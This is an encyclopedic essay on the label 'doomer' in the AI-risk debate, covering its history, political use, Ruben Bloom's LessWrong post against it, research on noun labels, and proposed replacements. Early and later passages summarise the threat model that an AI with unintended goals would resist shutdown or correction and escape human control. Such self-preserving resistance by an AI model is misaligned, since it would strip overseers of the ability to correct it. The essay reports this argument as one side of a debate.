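# Reasons not to say "doomer" in the debate about AI risk

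## The word "doomer" and the post that objects to it

"Doomer" is an informal name for someone who thinks that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, or at least that the risk is high enough to matter in decisions now. Opponents often use it mockingly, though some AI researchers use it neutrally among themselves. In a short post, *Some reasons to not say doomer*, Ruben Bloom (2023) argued that people would generally think more clearly without the word. The post raises the more general question of whether naming people after a conclusion makes the conclusion harder to judge.

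### Why some people expect a catastrophe

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and then to go beyond it. Some people worry about this because it is hard to give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. A system with somewhat different goals would have a reason to resist being shut down or rewritten, since either would keep it from reaching those goals. If it were also far more capable than people, it might succeed. People who find this argument convincing speak of existential risk from AI, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

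Sceptics dispute different parts of the argument. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, denies that a superintelligent machine would have any built-in drive to preserve itself. Others doubt that machines will acquire the abilities the argument depends on, or that they will improve themselves quickly enough to escape human control.

People on all sides of the debate give their "p(doom)", their own estimate of the probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the expression, in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly of AI's dangers. The estimates vary widely. LeCun has given less than 0.01%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given 10 to 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky,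 who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for being very pessimistic about AI, has given more than 95%.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within a hundred years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, because a minority gave high estimates. Such figures are hard to compare because people often give a p(doom) without specifying a time span or whether they assume that somebody builds AGI at all. Two people with the same number may disagree about nearly everything else, and there is no threshold above which someone counts as a doomer.

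LessWrong, where Tyler's comment appeared, is the public forum of the rationalist community, a loose circle of people who want to reason better and who took up the dangers of AI early. Yudkowsky founded it. The LessWrong team page names MIRI as the owner of the web domain, and the site's project lead, Oliver Habryka, lists progress on global catastrophic risks there as one of the site's purposes. Lightcone Infrastructure built the version of the forum that opened in 2017. EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure* describes it as an organisation that builds projects meant to safeguard humanity's long-term future. Someone who objects to "doomer" on this forum is therefore close to the people the word is used for, and so has a stake in the matter, but that doesn't make the reasons any worse.

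### From peak oil to AI

The word is much older than its use about AI. In the mid-2000s people used it on internet forums about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon peak and then decline, causing industrial society to collapse. Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006) sorted the believers into camps, all of which thought the end of modern life was inevitable. One camp, the "powerdowners", had a plan to wind civilisation down to a sustainable level, which the writer found hard to tell apart from doomsday. The writer had once warned friends and family and joined an online discussion group, but had since stopped believing. The term "ex-doomer" treats being a doomer as an identity the person once had, rather than an estimate they once held.

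Some of the peak-oil people took the name cheerfully. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, ran a website that urged readers to eat lower on the food chain, adapt their homes and think about not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger, advised fellow doomers to keep a positive attitude. In a newspaper report, Leland (2010) described Jennifer Wilkerson, a computer interface designer in Virginia who had spent three hours of a Saturday on a telephone course about life after petroleum. She jokingly called herself and others like her "doomers".

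Others disliked the name. Hemenway (2010) wrote in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* that many in the peak-oil community "chafe at the label of doomer". He partly agreed with the critics, admitting that many in his community do have an apocalyptic bent, and he pointed to websites and books with titles like *The Death of the Oil Economy*. Resilience's *Peak oil risks becoming an apocalyptic cult* complained that the press liked to paint the movement into "the doomer corner", perhaps to make activists look silly enough to ignore. It also blamed the activists for making this easy by frightening families already struggling with the mortgage. People were joking about the name, objecting to it and admitting that it partly fit years before anyone needed a word for pessimists about AI.

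The word "doomer" became more derisive in 2018, when an anonymous user of the image board 4chan posted a new variant of Wojak, a stock cartoon figure. Know Your Meme, a site that catalogues internet jokes, dates the post to 16 September and places it on the board /biz/, although another account places it on /r9k/. The new character, "Doomer", was a depressed 23-year-old alcoholic with "no hope of career advancement" and a high risk of opioid addiction. He was the gloomy counterpart of an earlier figure, the "30 Year-Old Boomer". According to MEL Magazine, 4chan users went on to create other such types, including "zoomer", "gloomer" and "bloomer", all modelled on a "boomer" meme that mocked the old and out of touch. "OK boomer", the catchphrase younger people use to dismiss their elders' opinions, belongs to the same family. Bloom hears it in "doomer" too, and thinks this is a good part of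 what is wrong with the word.

People who had never visited an image board then learned the word "doomer" from the debate about climate change. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* that there was no longer any real hope of averting climate catastrophe, and commentary on the essay spread the word. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, self-published a paper predicting that civilisation would break down in the near term. By March 2020 readers had downloaded it more than half a million times, and some described themselves as climate doomers. The climate scientist Michael Mann called Bendell's framing "doomist" and warned that it would lead to the same inaction as outright denial.

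By this time the word suggested giving up. The 4chan character had stopped trying, and Mann accused climate doomers of encouraging other people to stop. That meaning fits the AI debate badly, because many of the people whom opponents call AI doomers campaign for regulation or do research meant to prevent the disaster. A listener who knows the word from the cartoon may still take them for fatalists.

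The word's first use about AI is harder to date. LessWrong users had used "doom" as shorthand since 2009, and the memes had made the "-er" form familiar, so several people may have combined the two independently once p(doom) was in the news. In July 2023, Bloom called it a common term for people with pessimistic views about AI.

### Who says it now

The word has since moved from Twitter into American politics, largely through David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who became President Trump's adviser on AI. In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Fortune (2025), he was responding to fears about the economy as well as the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence. The phrase dismisses both together, although a person can expect mass unemployment without expecting extinction.

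Sacks has also applied the word to Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI there is. According to people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, cited in TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*, he regards the company as one of a group of "AI doomers" who slow progress down with regulation. Used this way, the word depends on whether someone supports regulation, not on how likely they think a catastrophe is. By September 2026 Sacks was speaking of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials, as Basu (2026) reported for Axios in *I am the Hoax Buster*. The phrase presents a belief about AI as the product of an organised interest, and anyone who accepts that has no need to look at the arguments.

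The same article also uses the word descriptively. It reports on a series of posts in which Trump called fears about AI a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy". Basu sums them up by writing that Trump grouped "AI doomerism" with the Russia investigation and climate change. The term is Basu's own here and only names the view Trump is attacking. But it appears a few lines from Sacks's version, and readers probably find it hard to keep the two apart.

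Other journalists use the word descriptively but mark it as somebody else's term. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) referred to the "so-called AI doomer mindset" and explained it as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. This definition is very wide, since it would include someone who expects AI to do more harm than good through lost jobs and bad information but has never thought about extinction.

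A lighter use appears in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a 2026 column about officials who had scorned AI safety a year earlier and were reconsidering because of a new AI model. The columnist recalls Vice President JD Vance telling a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The title is teasing, but "moment" suggests a temporary change of mind, so of all these examples it comes closest to using "doomer" for an opinion instead of a kind of person.

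Critics of AI risk claims use "doomer" as a group name. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay discussed on LessWrong, uses the word in its title for the people whose strategy it attacks. Most of the title's scorn comes from the word "failed", but one commenter still objected to the label. The commenter wrote that speaking of a single AI doomer movement was one of several rhetorical moves that made it easy to stay on a "high horse".

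"Doomer" also still echoes "OK boomer". Sugata AI's *AI and the end of humanity* reproduces a September 2026 CNN headline in which a Trump official answers the latest warnings with "OK, 'doomer'". The joke works only for readers who know the older catchphrase, which people use to end a conversation.

### The post

Bloom published the post on LessWrong on 9 July 2023 under the username Ruby. The LessWrong team page gives Bloom's full name and some background. Bloom studied electrical engineering and philosophy, worked as a data scientist and product manager, and in 2019 joined the team that runs the site. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another LessWrong writer, did not write the post, though some readers look for it under that name.

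The post had a modest reception. A saved page from the forum's archive shows it with 48 points, the site's tally of readers' votes, and 18 comments. An essay from the day before, on when AGI will arrive, has 148 points and 67 comments on the same page. *Some reasons to not say doomer* is also on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and shares many members with LessWrong.

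Bloom claims that "doomer" is "not a helpful term on net" because it turns a belief into an identity, many people use it as an insult, and people don't agree on what it means. Bloom wrote the post "more to surface reasons (explain) than make a call-to-action (persuade)", and wanted to hear objections before telling anyone to say something else. Bloom also grants that not everyone who says "doomer" means it unkindly, and that people on Twitter, where space is short, legitimately need something briefer than "person with high P(Doom) who is worried about AI".

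Several commenters wondered who the post was for. One thought the people who needed convincing were on Twitter, where Bloom had found the hostile examples that illustrate the post. Another had never seen anyone on LessWrong call someone else a doomer, and expected outsiders to dismiss the post as a doomer's complaint about the name. Habryka replied that the word was quite common in Berkeley, at Constellation (a shared workspace for people in AI safety), and at Open Philanthropy (a large funder of their work). He said people there often used it without meaning a slur, to refer to what they saw as a real cluster of views. This surprised the first commenter, who knew the word as a pejorative from Twitter and had no idea anyone said it aloud.

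Bloom then named the intended audience: people in roughly the same social circle who had picked up "doomer" as the default term, had no strong desire to mock or dismiss anyone, and wanted a productive conversation with the people they were describing. Bloom had included the Twitter screenshots as evidence that others used the word with contempt. Sacks, who means the insult, is not the kind of reader the post was for. People closer to Bloom than the commenters supposed had also used the word. Raymond Arnold, a colleague on the LessWrong team, had told Bloom that he had used it recently, and Bloom admitted to perhaps having said it a few times too.

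## The reasons against the word, and the replies

### From a belief to an identity

Bloom's main argument is that calling someone a doomer turns a belief into a lasting trait, whereas someone who says "given the arguments and evidence I have, I believe X" is reporting a belief that new evidence could change. The label also creates a class of non-doomers. (By July 2023 Bloom had also heard "foomer", presumably from "foom", slang for an AI improving itself explosively fast.) People tend to believe what those around them believe, so pessimists and optimists about AI already form visible clusters, and naming the clusters makes it easy to treat them as tribes. Bloom expects that people will then start discussing each other instead of the evidence, and a person is easier to dismiss than an argument. Bloom also expects changing one's mind to get harder, because it means becoming the odd one out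 among friends.

Bloom takes the idea that identity spoils argument from an essay by the start-up investor Paul Graham. Graham (2009), in *Keep Your Identity Small*, asked why online discussions of religion and politics are unproductive while discussions of JavaScript or baking are often useful. He thought the difference was whether the participants had made the topic part of their identity. He rejected the explanation that political and religious questions have no definite answers, because the cost of a new government policy is a definite number and people argue about it just as badly. A discussion of a battle would probably go wrong if citizens of the countries that fought it took part, but with a Bronze Age battle nobody would know which side to be on. He advised letting as few things as possible into one's identity.

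Graham offers examples rather than data, and he is writing about names people give themselves: "The more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you." But "doomer" mostly comes from other people, and someone can be called one every day without ever seeing themselves that way. So Bloom's argument must also show either that the people called doomers come to think of themselves as doomers, or that the word mostly harms the thinking of those who say it. Hoffman, in *Shape Your Identity Or It Will Shape You*, agrees with Graham that a threat to identity makes people defensive, but thinks identity is an unavoidable part of life and that pretending otherwise doesn't solve the problem. That seems right, but Bloom's point still holds, because people can have an identity without building it around a forecast.

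One commenter on the post objected that all this applies to almost every label for a group of people, not just to "doomer". Bloom replied that people chose the names "Rationalist" and "Effective Altruist" for themselves, and that these names refer to broad ideologies, whereas "doomer" refers to a narrow empirical belief on which evidence is still coming in and people often change their minds. Bloom added that being a Rationalist is a clear group membership that nobody takes up or drops lightly, and thinks a prediction about AI should be easier to drop.

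Graham supports this contrast in a footnote to his essay. He allows that "scientist" may be a harmless label, because it commits a person only to following the evidence, whereas a biblical literalist is committed in advance to rejecting natural selection. By that test "Rationalist" is in principle safer than "doomer", because it refers to a way of reasoning and "doomer" refers to a conclusion. But many Rationalists share many conclusions too, including some about AI, so the difference is one of degree.

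Another commenter blamed the tribalism on social media, where people post for an audience of followers, and expected that dropping one word would make a negligible difference. This is plausible for Twitter, but it doesn't explain why, according to Habryka, people in Berkeley offices said "doomer" aloud to colleagues. A bigger problem for the case against the word is that Bloom admits to having reacted with surprise when someone gave an unexpected p(doom), which put pressure on the person to conform without any use of the word "doomer".

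A similar dispute followed Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), a LessWrong post that King describes as complete speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. King thinks constant talk of p(doom) helps to "reify 'doomers' as a single group", which opponents can then dismiss as soon as one member makes a bad argument. A commenter replied that believing AI may well kill everyone marks out the tribe a thousand times more strongly than any term does. King disagreed, suspecting that most people take positions on the signals that go with ideas rather than on the ideas themselves. King's example was people who reject the name "effective altruist" but still try to give to effective charities. Some people might likewise come to think AI is risky if they can do so without becoming doomers.

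### Carrot-eaters and voters

Psychologists have tested parts of this. Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman ran the experiment closest to Bloom's claim, in *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers* (1999). They told 115 children, aged five and seven, about imaginary people such as Rose, who eats a lot of carrots. Half the children then heard a noun, "She is a carrot-eater", and the other half heard a description, "She eats carrots whenever she can". The two versions gave practically the same information, but the children who heard the noun judged the characteristic significantly more stable over time and across situations.

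General statements about a group can have a similar effect. Children and adults who heard such statements about an invented people called Zarpies were more inclined to see the Zarpies' traits as inborn than participants who heard other wordings. Sentences that begin "Doomers think" are also general statements about a group.

This supports the first step of Bloom's argument, that a noun makes a characteristic look like a fixed part of someone. But the children knew nothing else about Rose, while an adult who calls a colleague a doomer usually knows a lot about that colleague. The experiment also measured how lasting the characteristic seemed, not whether the children would listen less carefully to the arguments of someone described with a noun.

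The best-known research on how a noun affects the person it describes is about voting. In 2011 Christopher Bryan, Gregory Walton and colleagues gave people a ten-question survey about an upcoming election. One version asked how important it was to them "to be a voter", the other how important it was "to vote". The researchers reasoned that the noun lets people claim an identity by acting. Gerber, Huber and colleagues restate the results in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* (2016). Among 34 people in the first experiment, those who got the noun were more interested in registering, at 4.4 against 3.4 on a five-point scale. The other two experiments used official records of who had voted. In California in 2008, with 88 people, turnout was 95.5% after the noun and 81.8% after the verb. In New Jersey in 2009, with 214 people, it was 89.9% and 79.0%.

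Gerber and colleagues then asked the same questions by telephone on a much larger scale, in the four days before the 2014 primaries in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. They reached 4,468 people with one version or the other, and 30.1% of the noun group and 31.1% of the verb group voted. The data are consistent with the noun raising turnout by up to about two percentage points or lowering it by up to about four, whereas the original result was an increase of 11 to 14 points. An ordinary reminder to vote, which was much shorter, worked better than either survey.

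Members of the original team objected that many of these primaries were uncontested, and that people don't long to be "a voter" in an election that gets no attention. Gerber's group ran a second experiment in more prominent contests and again reported no effect. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, reanalysed those data. They objected that the experiment had included people who answered up to three days before the election, or on election day, when some had probably voted already. Using only the answers from the day before, they found that many of the obvious ways of analysing the data did show the effect.

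Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, reported a third attempt, which meets most of these objections. They ran it online the day before the 2016 presidential election, with 2,219 registered voters in seven states and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Turnout was 75.9% after the noun, 78.5% after the verb and 77.8% after irrelevant questions about shopping. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. In *Big if true*, a review of the whole dispute, the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientists Bullock and Sood (2026) point out that efforts to raise turnout usually add between zero and four percentage points. If the original result were right, changing the wording would be perhaps the most powerful method anyone has found. Sampling error in two small experiments is a more likely explanation for that result.

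Noun wording did better in *How subtle linguistic cues prevent unethical behaviors*, a preregistered 2020 study from Japan, where a moral reminder curbed unethical behaviour more when it used a noun than when it used a verb. Nouns may therefore sometimes affect conduct. But even the theory behind the voting study doesn't predict that calling people doomers will make them gloomier. One of the voting study's researchers told National Geographic, for *The power of nouns*, that the noun has to describe an identity people want, and that the team had so far had no success with unflattering ones like "energy hog". If anything, the theory would predict that people try to avoid being doomers.

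The experiments therefore provide some support for Bloom's claims about the people who say or hear the word, but very little for the claims about the people it describes. No participant had to weigh new evidence about a disputed forecast, which is the behaviour Bloom is worried about.

### A name other people chose

Bloom's second objection applies even if the word doesn't affect anyone's reasoning. People who fit the description seem to call themselves "doomers" much less than others do, and many of those others mean it as mockery. Bloom says that in most areas of life, it would look hostile to apply a name to people who didn't choose it and mostly haven't adopted it. People who feel ridiculed don't discuss things well, so it is better to avoid the word even when one means no harm by it. Bloom concedes that people who mostly talk to others with the same belief have little need of a name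 for it, so the fact that they don't use the word may not mean they reject it.

Habryka's report about Constellation and Open Philanthropy is the best reply, because it shows people using the word, without contempt, for a group they partly belong to or work beside. That settles what those speakers mean, but once the word is widely used as an insult, a speaker who means it neutrally can't count on listeners to take it that way.

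One commenter said people should recognise the word as a slur and treat anyone who used it as unserious, which would mean dismissing the Berkeley colleagues as well as the hecklers. Another expected the critics to shrug off the complaint and answer that the other side had started it by calling them "AI Risk Deniers". Habryka asked whether anyone had done that, and the commenter remembered a meme but couldn't find it. A third commenter said they would rather be rude than inaccurate, and that it was up to the doomers to supply a better name.

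The word also invites an inference that Bloom's post doesn't discuss, that these prophets of doom are wrong because earlier ones were. People can make this inference without the word. In the LessWrong essay *Consider chilling out in 2028*, the writer recalls parents who had been told in their youth that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and who then lived through alarms about overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. They responded to each new fear with "Oh. Yep. This again." The father thought people were projecting their fear of death onto the world. "Doomer" makes the inference quicker, since it puts AI researchers, peak-oil bloggers and street preachers in one category before anyone has compared their reasons.

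In October 2025 Algon, a LessWrong user, disputed the premise, arguing that many of the people who warned against new technologies in the past had been right about the harm, and that later generations had simply got used to it. One reader replied that there are "doomers and doomers". The reader objected that Algon's examples were about social decline, whereas the fear about AI is of extinction, and that people who predicted the end of the world have so far always been wrong. The reader has a point about the examples, but we would see only failed predictions of human extinction in any case, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. False alarms are common, which is a good reason to ask for strong arguments, but that isn't evidence about whether a machine with the wrong goals would resist being switched off.

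### People who call themselves doomers

Groups sometimes adopt a hostile name and use it until it no longer insults them. Bloom thinks this may have happened with "Rats", a short form of "Rationalists" that now carries little ill will, and accepts that it could happen with "doomer". One commenter had already seen people reclaim the word, usually in reply to someone who had used it to demean them. Bloom replies that reclaiming "doomer" would remove the insult but not the group identity, because the word would still name a group.

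The word clearly doesn't hurt Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur who hosts a podcast called Doom Debates. A fellow podcaster introduced him, in *Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us” Arguments*, as someone who "considers himself a doomer". In a 2026 interview, *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he also calls himself a "nuclear doomer", because he puts the chance of a nuclear war that sends humanity back to the Stone Age at 1% a year. He admiringly describes Geoffrey Hinton as a "20%-plus AI doomer".

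The interview offers evidence on both sides of the identity problem. Shapira puts the chance of doom at 50% by 2050, but he says he is flexible by "tens of percents" in either direction and thinks a guest who says 12% is being perfectly sane. He holds his estimate as lightly as Bloom asks. But he also explains that he uses the figure of 50% partly to express how overconfident he finds people who say 0.01%, so the number partly signals which camp he belongs to. Shapira, now 38, has accepted Yudkowsky's arguments since he was 20, before the word had its current use, so the label can't have caused his conviction. People without a label also seem to be stubborn. A segment of another of his episodes, *Rationalist podcasts unite*, is about why his guests never change their minds, "and the one who did".

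Other people who accepted the name have changed their views. Borretti, in *The Education of a Doomer*, used to assume that people would want to stay in control of AI systems, and now expects them to hand control over, perhaps willingly. But he became more pessimistic, which is the change a doomer identity would be least likely to prevent. The peak-oil blogger who confessed to being an "ex-doomer" is a better counterexample, because he stopped believing altogether. His case shows that someone can give up the identity Bloom fears, though it doesn't show how many others stayed in because leaving was awkward.

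### One word, several claims

Bloom began the post thinking that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above 80% or so. After asking a few questions at a party, Bloom found that some people did mean this, but some meant anyone who thinks AI is a big problem worth worrying about, even at 5%. Others meant a particular set of researchers around MIRI, such as Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Evan Hubinger. A commenter used the word for a bundle of beliefs: that doom is likely, that AI will have little effect on the world until it is suddenly very dangerous, and that the most powerful systems will be highly rational agents.

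The definitions differ enough that the same sentence can be true under one and false under another. An example is "at least half of AI researchers are doomers", applied to those who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023. Their median estimate was 5%, so at least half gave 5% or more, and the sentence is true if a 5% risk is enough to make someone a doomer. It is false under the 80% definition, because the mean was 14.4% and would have been higher if more than 18% of the respondents had answered 80% or more. Shapira, at 50%, isn't a doomer under that definition either.

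This matters most when someone argues against doomers. A critic may show that nobody has good grounds for 80% confidence in extinction, but that doesn't mean governments can relax, because a government could reasonably act on a 5% chance that everyone dies. Disagreement about dates causes similar confusion. In The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights*, a writer lists replies to an argument they had published against AI doom. One reply was "You're still a doomer", just with longer timelines. That reader cared about whether the disaster comes at all, and someone more concerned with the next ten years would not have called the writer a doomer.

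Calling everyone above a fixed p(doom) a doomer doesn't solve the problem because, as King points out, p(doom) is ambiguous too. Whether the question assumes AGI can matter a great deal. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 90% chance that it would kill us, while another thinks AGI is 90% likely by then and only 20% likely to kill us. Both give an 18% chance of our dying from AGI by 2050, although the first doubts that AGI will arrive by then and the second doubts that it is so dangerous. If the question assumes AGI, only the first passes an 80% threshold.

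The word "doom" is no clearer than the probability attached to it. A commenter on King's post imagined Alice, who puts the probability of doom at 90%, and Bob, who puts it at 5%. Alice is referring to humanity losing control of its future, which counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, while Bob is referring to extinction. Bob also thinks a loss of control is 95% likely, but considers it an acceptable downside of building AI. The two agree about what will probably happen, yet a threshold set between their numbers would make Alice a doomer and Bob an optimist.

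Even a careful speaker can slip between meanings. When his interviewer asked what the 50% referred to, Shapira first said that humanity would lose more than 99% of all future value, then offered a perhaps cleaner definition, that the future would hold less value than the present. He also said that a naive projection of economic growth makes the future worth a quadrillion times the present. If humanity got only a thousandth of that, it would be doomed by his first definition and a trillion times better off than today by his second. King advises specifying exactly which events one means if the listener understands probability, and otherwise using ordinary phrases like "It's risky."

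## Names proposed instead of "doomer"

Phrases like "It's risky" work for talking about AI, but people sometimes need to talk about each other. A reporter covering a campaign to regulate AI has to call the campaigners something, and so do the campaign's opponents. One commenter on Bloom's post objected that anyone who wants others to stop saying "doomer" must therefore offer a specific alternative. The commenter argued that people were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on "a very significant political program", so others would of course talk about it and use some name for it.

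### Inaccurate or rude

According to this commenter, doomers used to call themselves the "AI safety community" or the "AI alignment community" (alignment means giving AI systems the goals their makers intend). Then Yudkowsky campaigned to replace both names with "AI notkilleveryoneism", which few people adopted. Critics now heard that "AI safety" referred to other people with a different programme and that "doomer" was rude. The commenter chose to say "doomer" anyway, but offered to switch if the doomers ever agreed on a new name and used it among themselves.

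Ben Landau-Taylor gives a longer version of this history in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* (Palladium Magazine, 31 January 2025). He mainly argues that the movement has sped up the technology it fears by persuading first entrepreneurs and now governments that AI is the key to the future. He also writes that groups with smaller worries, such as misinformation and biased algorithms, took over the name "AI safety" to borrow the authority of the scientists who had warned of extinction. The movement didn't want a public fight, so it changed its name to "AI alignment", but outsiders took over that name too. Yudkowsky then meant "AI notkilleveryoneism" to be a name that nobody could take over. Landau-Taylor says he regrets being rude, but uses "AI Doomers" because no other clear, short name exists.

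The essay follows the comment so closely, including the regret about rudeness, that it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Landau-Taylor does have some first-hand knowledge. He recalls questioning the head of MIRI about its strategy in 2013, and a reader discussing *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* on LessWrong noted that he has been in the wider rationalist community for some time.

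But he gives no evidence that other groups tried to borrow anyone's authority, and the names could have lost their meaning without that. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter worried about extinction said that people hear "safety" and think of self-driving cars that don't crash. They also considered "alignment" already broken, because InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, had carried that label without seeming to reduce existential risk at all. The person who started the discussion disliked "safety" because a useless AI could still be safe, whereas the real aim was for the long-run future to go well.

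The movement didn't really abandon "AI safety" either. Landau-Taylor's own list of its lobbyists and activists includes the Center for AI Safety and the Safe AI Forum. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered critics who say that their work at the company Mechanize will destroy the world, and called those critics "the AI safety community". They had no reason to be polite to these opponents, but they still named the group without using "doomer".

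So the commenter overstated the choice between being inaccurate and being rude. Another commenter asked who the other people now called "AI safety" were. Someone guessed that Yudkowsky meant researchers like Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and got the reply that people usually call that field AI ethics. "AI safety community" is still too broad, since some of its members work on making AI reliable and don't expect a catastrophe. But it is short, many of the people it describes use it, and the context usually makes clear who is meant.

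### Pessimists, preppers and strategists

A good replacement would be accurate, short and acceptable to the people it describes. "AI notkilleveryoneism" is hard to mistake for a campaign against biased algorithms, but it doesn't fit people who fear that AI will take control permanently and leave most of humanity alive, and a LessWrong commenter complained that talk of AI killing "literally everyone" gives up some accuracy for convenience. It is also the name of a cause, so its supporters would have to be called "notkilleveryoneists". According to Landau-Taylor, even the people it was meant for didn't adopt it.

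Bloom prefers a plain description that fits what the speaker means, such as "people who assign 80+% to Doom" or, in the wider sense, people who consider AI a serious worry. This is the most accurate option, and it would offend hardly anyone. Bloom thinks its length may be an advantage, because it acts as "a tax on talking about people" when it would be better to talk about evidence. The description works in a conversation about forecasts, but it is less useful to the reporter, because the campaigners don't share a probability and the phrase is too long for a headline.

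For people who need a shorter term, Bloom suggests "AI pessimist" for someone who thinks a bad outcome quite likely and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks it possible enough to worry about. The second is vague, since people who are concerned about AI may be thinking of their jobs or their children's homework. It is also awkward to use as a noun, which may be an advantage, because the children in Gelman and Heyman's experiment took a noun as a sign of a more lasting characteristic.

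"AI pessimist" has a more serious problem. One commenter pointed out that it also fits Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who are very pessimistic about AI but "savagely critical" of the idea that it will cause extinction. A name that covers both the people who make an argument and some of its harshest critics is no use for discussing that argument. The commenter who wanted a replacement thought "AI pessimist" wasn't a terrible candidate, but expected other groups to take it over as they had "AI safety".

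The name "pessimist" can also mislead about the people it is meant for, such as Yoshua Bengio. LeCun had publicly urged scientists who don't believe in AI extinction scenarios, or who think people can make AI safe, to speak up. Bengio answered that the issue was prudence, not belief in a particular scenario. He agreed that people can influence how AI turns out, but objected that they were investing 50 to 100 times more in making it capable than in safety and governance. Some press reports then called LeCun the optimist and Bengio the pessimist, although Bengio was arguing for spending money on a problem he thought people could do something about.

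A LessWrong user unhappy with those reports proposed "AI strategist" for people like Bengio and Yudkowsky. They might well accept the name, but it isn't accurate, because it doesn't mention danger and would fit anyone with a plan for AI. A self-described AI optimist found the proposal biased and close to insulting. This reader wrote "It's not that deep" and said that optimists think AI will go well and pessimists think it will go badly.

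Another suggestion was "MIRI-style pessimist". It came from the commenter who used "doomer" for a set of beliefs about sudden, highly rational AI as well as a high p(doom), because "AI pessimist" covers only the high p(doom). Bloom liked the suggestion, calling it much more precise and free of built-in hostility, and another reader was glad that it didn't lump in other kinds of pessimists. It is probably the best of the short names for use among people who know MIRI. Outsiders would need an explanation first, and it leaves out Bengio and everyone else who came to worry by another route.

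Nevin Freeman also looked for a replacement and settled on "AI prepper". A prepper is someone who stores food and learns survival skills in case society collapses. The name is short and sounds practical, but people already use it in the ordinary sense of "prepper". *Issue 001* of the newsletter The AI Prepper opens with anxious posts by technology insiders advising readers to forage and stock up on supplies. Such preparations might help someone survive an economic collapse, but not human extinction. Of two LessWrong users who discussed the name, one thought it didn't seem great, and the other found it a definite improvement but still preferred "strategist".

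### Bensinger's scale

In 2024 Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, proposed a set of labels to replace "doomer". MIRI's *July 2024 Newsletter* reported his suggestion and noted that "AI doomer" has no consistent meaning. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explanation for newcomers, includes the terms. People with a p(doom) below 2% are "AGI risk fractionalists", those at about 2 to 20% are "AGI-wary", those at about 20 to 80% are "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80% are "AGI-grim".

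Bensinger has separate terms, such as "AGI variabilist" and "AGI eventualist", for views on whether and when to build AGI. "Doomer" tends to combine those views with predictions about whether AGI will lead to disaster, as it does when Sacks uses it. But the person who objected to the word "safety" on the Effective Altruism Forum expected humanity to destroy itself with AGI and still thought it critically important to build superintelligence eventually.

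The scale is more accurate than any single name, and because it comes from inside MIRI, the people most often called doomers would probably accept it. Three of its four terms are adjectives, so they sound less like names for kinds of people. The terms are short enough, but not all are easy to understand. A newcomer could guess roughly what "AGI-wary" means, but not "variabilist". "Alarmed" and "grim" also describe moods, though a person can calmly believe in a 30% risk. According to AISafety.info, no alternative to "AI doomer", including these terms, has gained traction.

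### Who was a doomer in March 2023?

In March 2023, Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among rationalists, collected estimates to explain why he was less of a doomer than some other people. To show how Bensinger's scale works, the table places those estimates on it and compares them with two definitions of "doomer". One is the 80% threshold that Bloom first had in mind. The other is a 10% threshold from *Varieties of Doom*, based on the idea that anyone above it has no real choice left about how to act. *Varieties of Doom* rejects that idea, and its author has sometimes given a p(doom) of 12%.

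| Person | Estimate in March 2023 | Bensinger's term | Doomer if above 10%? | Doomer if above 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% | Between fractionalist and AGI-wary | No | No |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% | AGI-wary | No | No |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 10–20% | AGI-wary | Yes, except at the very bottom of the range | No |
| Scott Alexander | About 33% | AGI-alarmed | Yes | No |
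| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% | AGI-alarmed | Yes | No |
| Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy | 50%, on a somewhat different question | AGI-alarmed | Yes | No |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 90% | AGI-grim | Yes | Yes |

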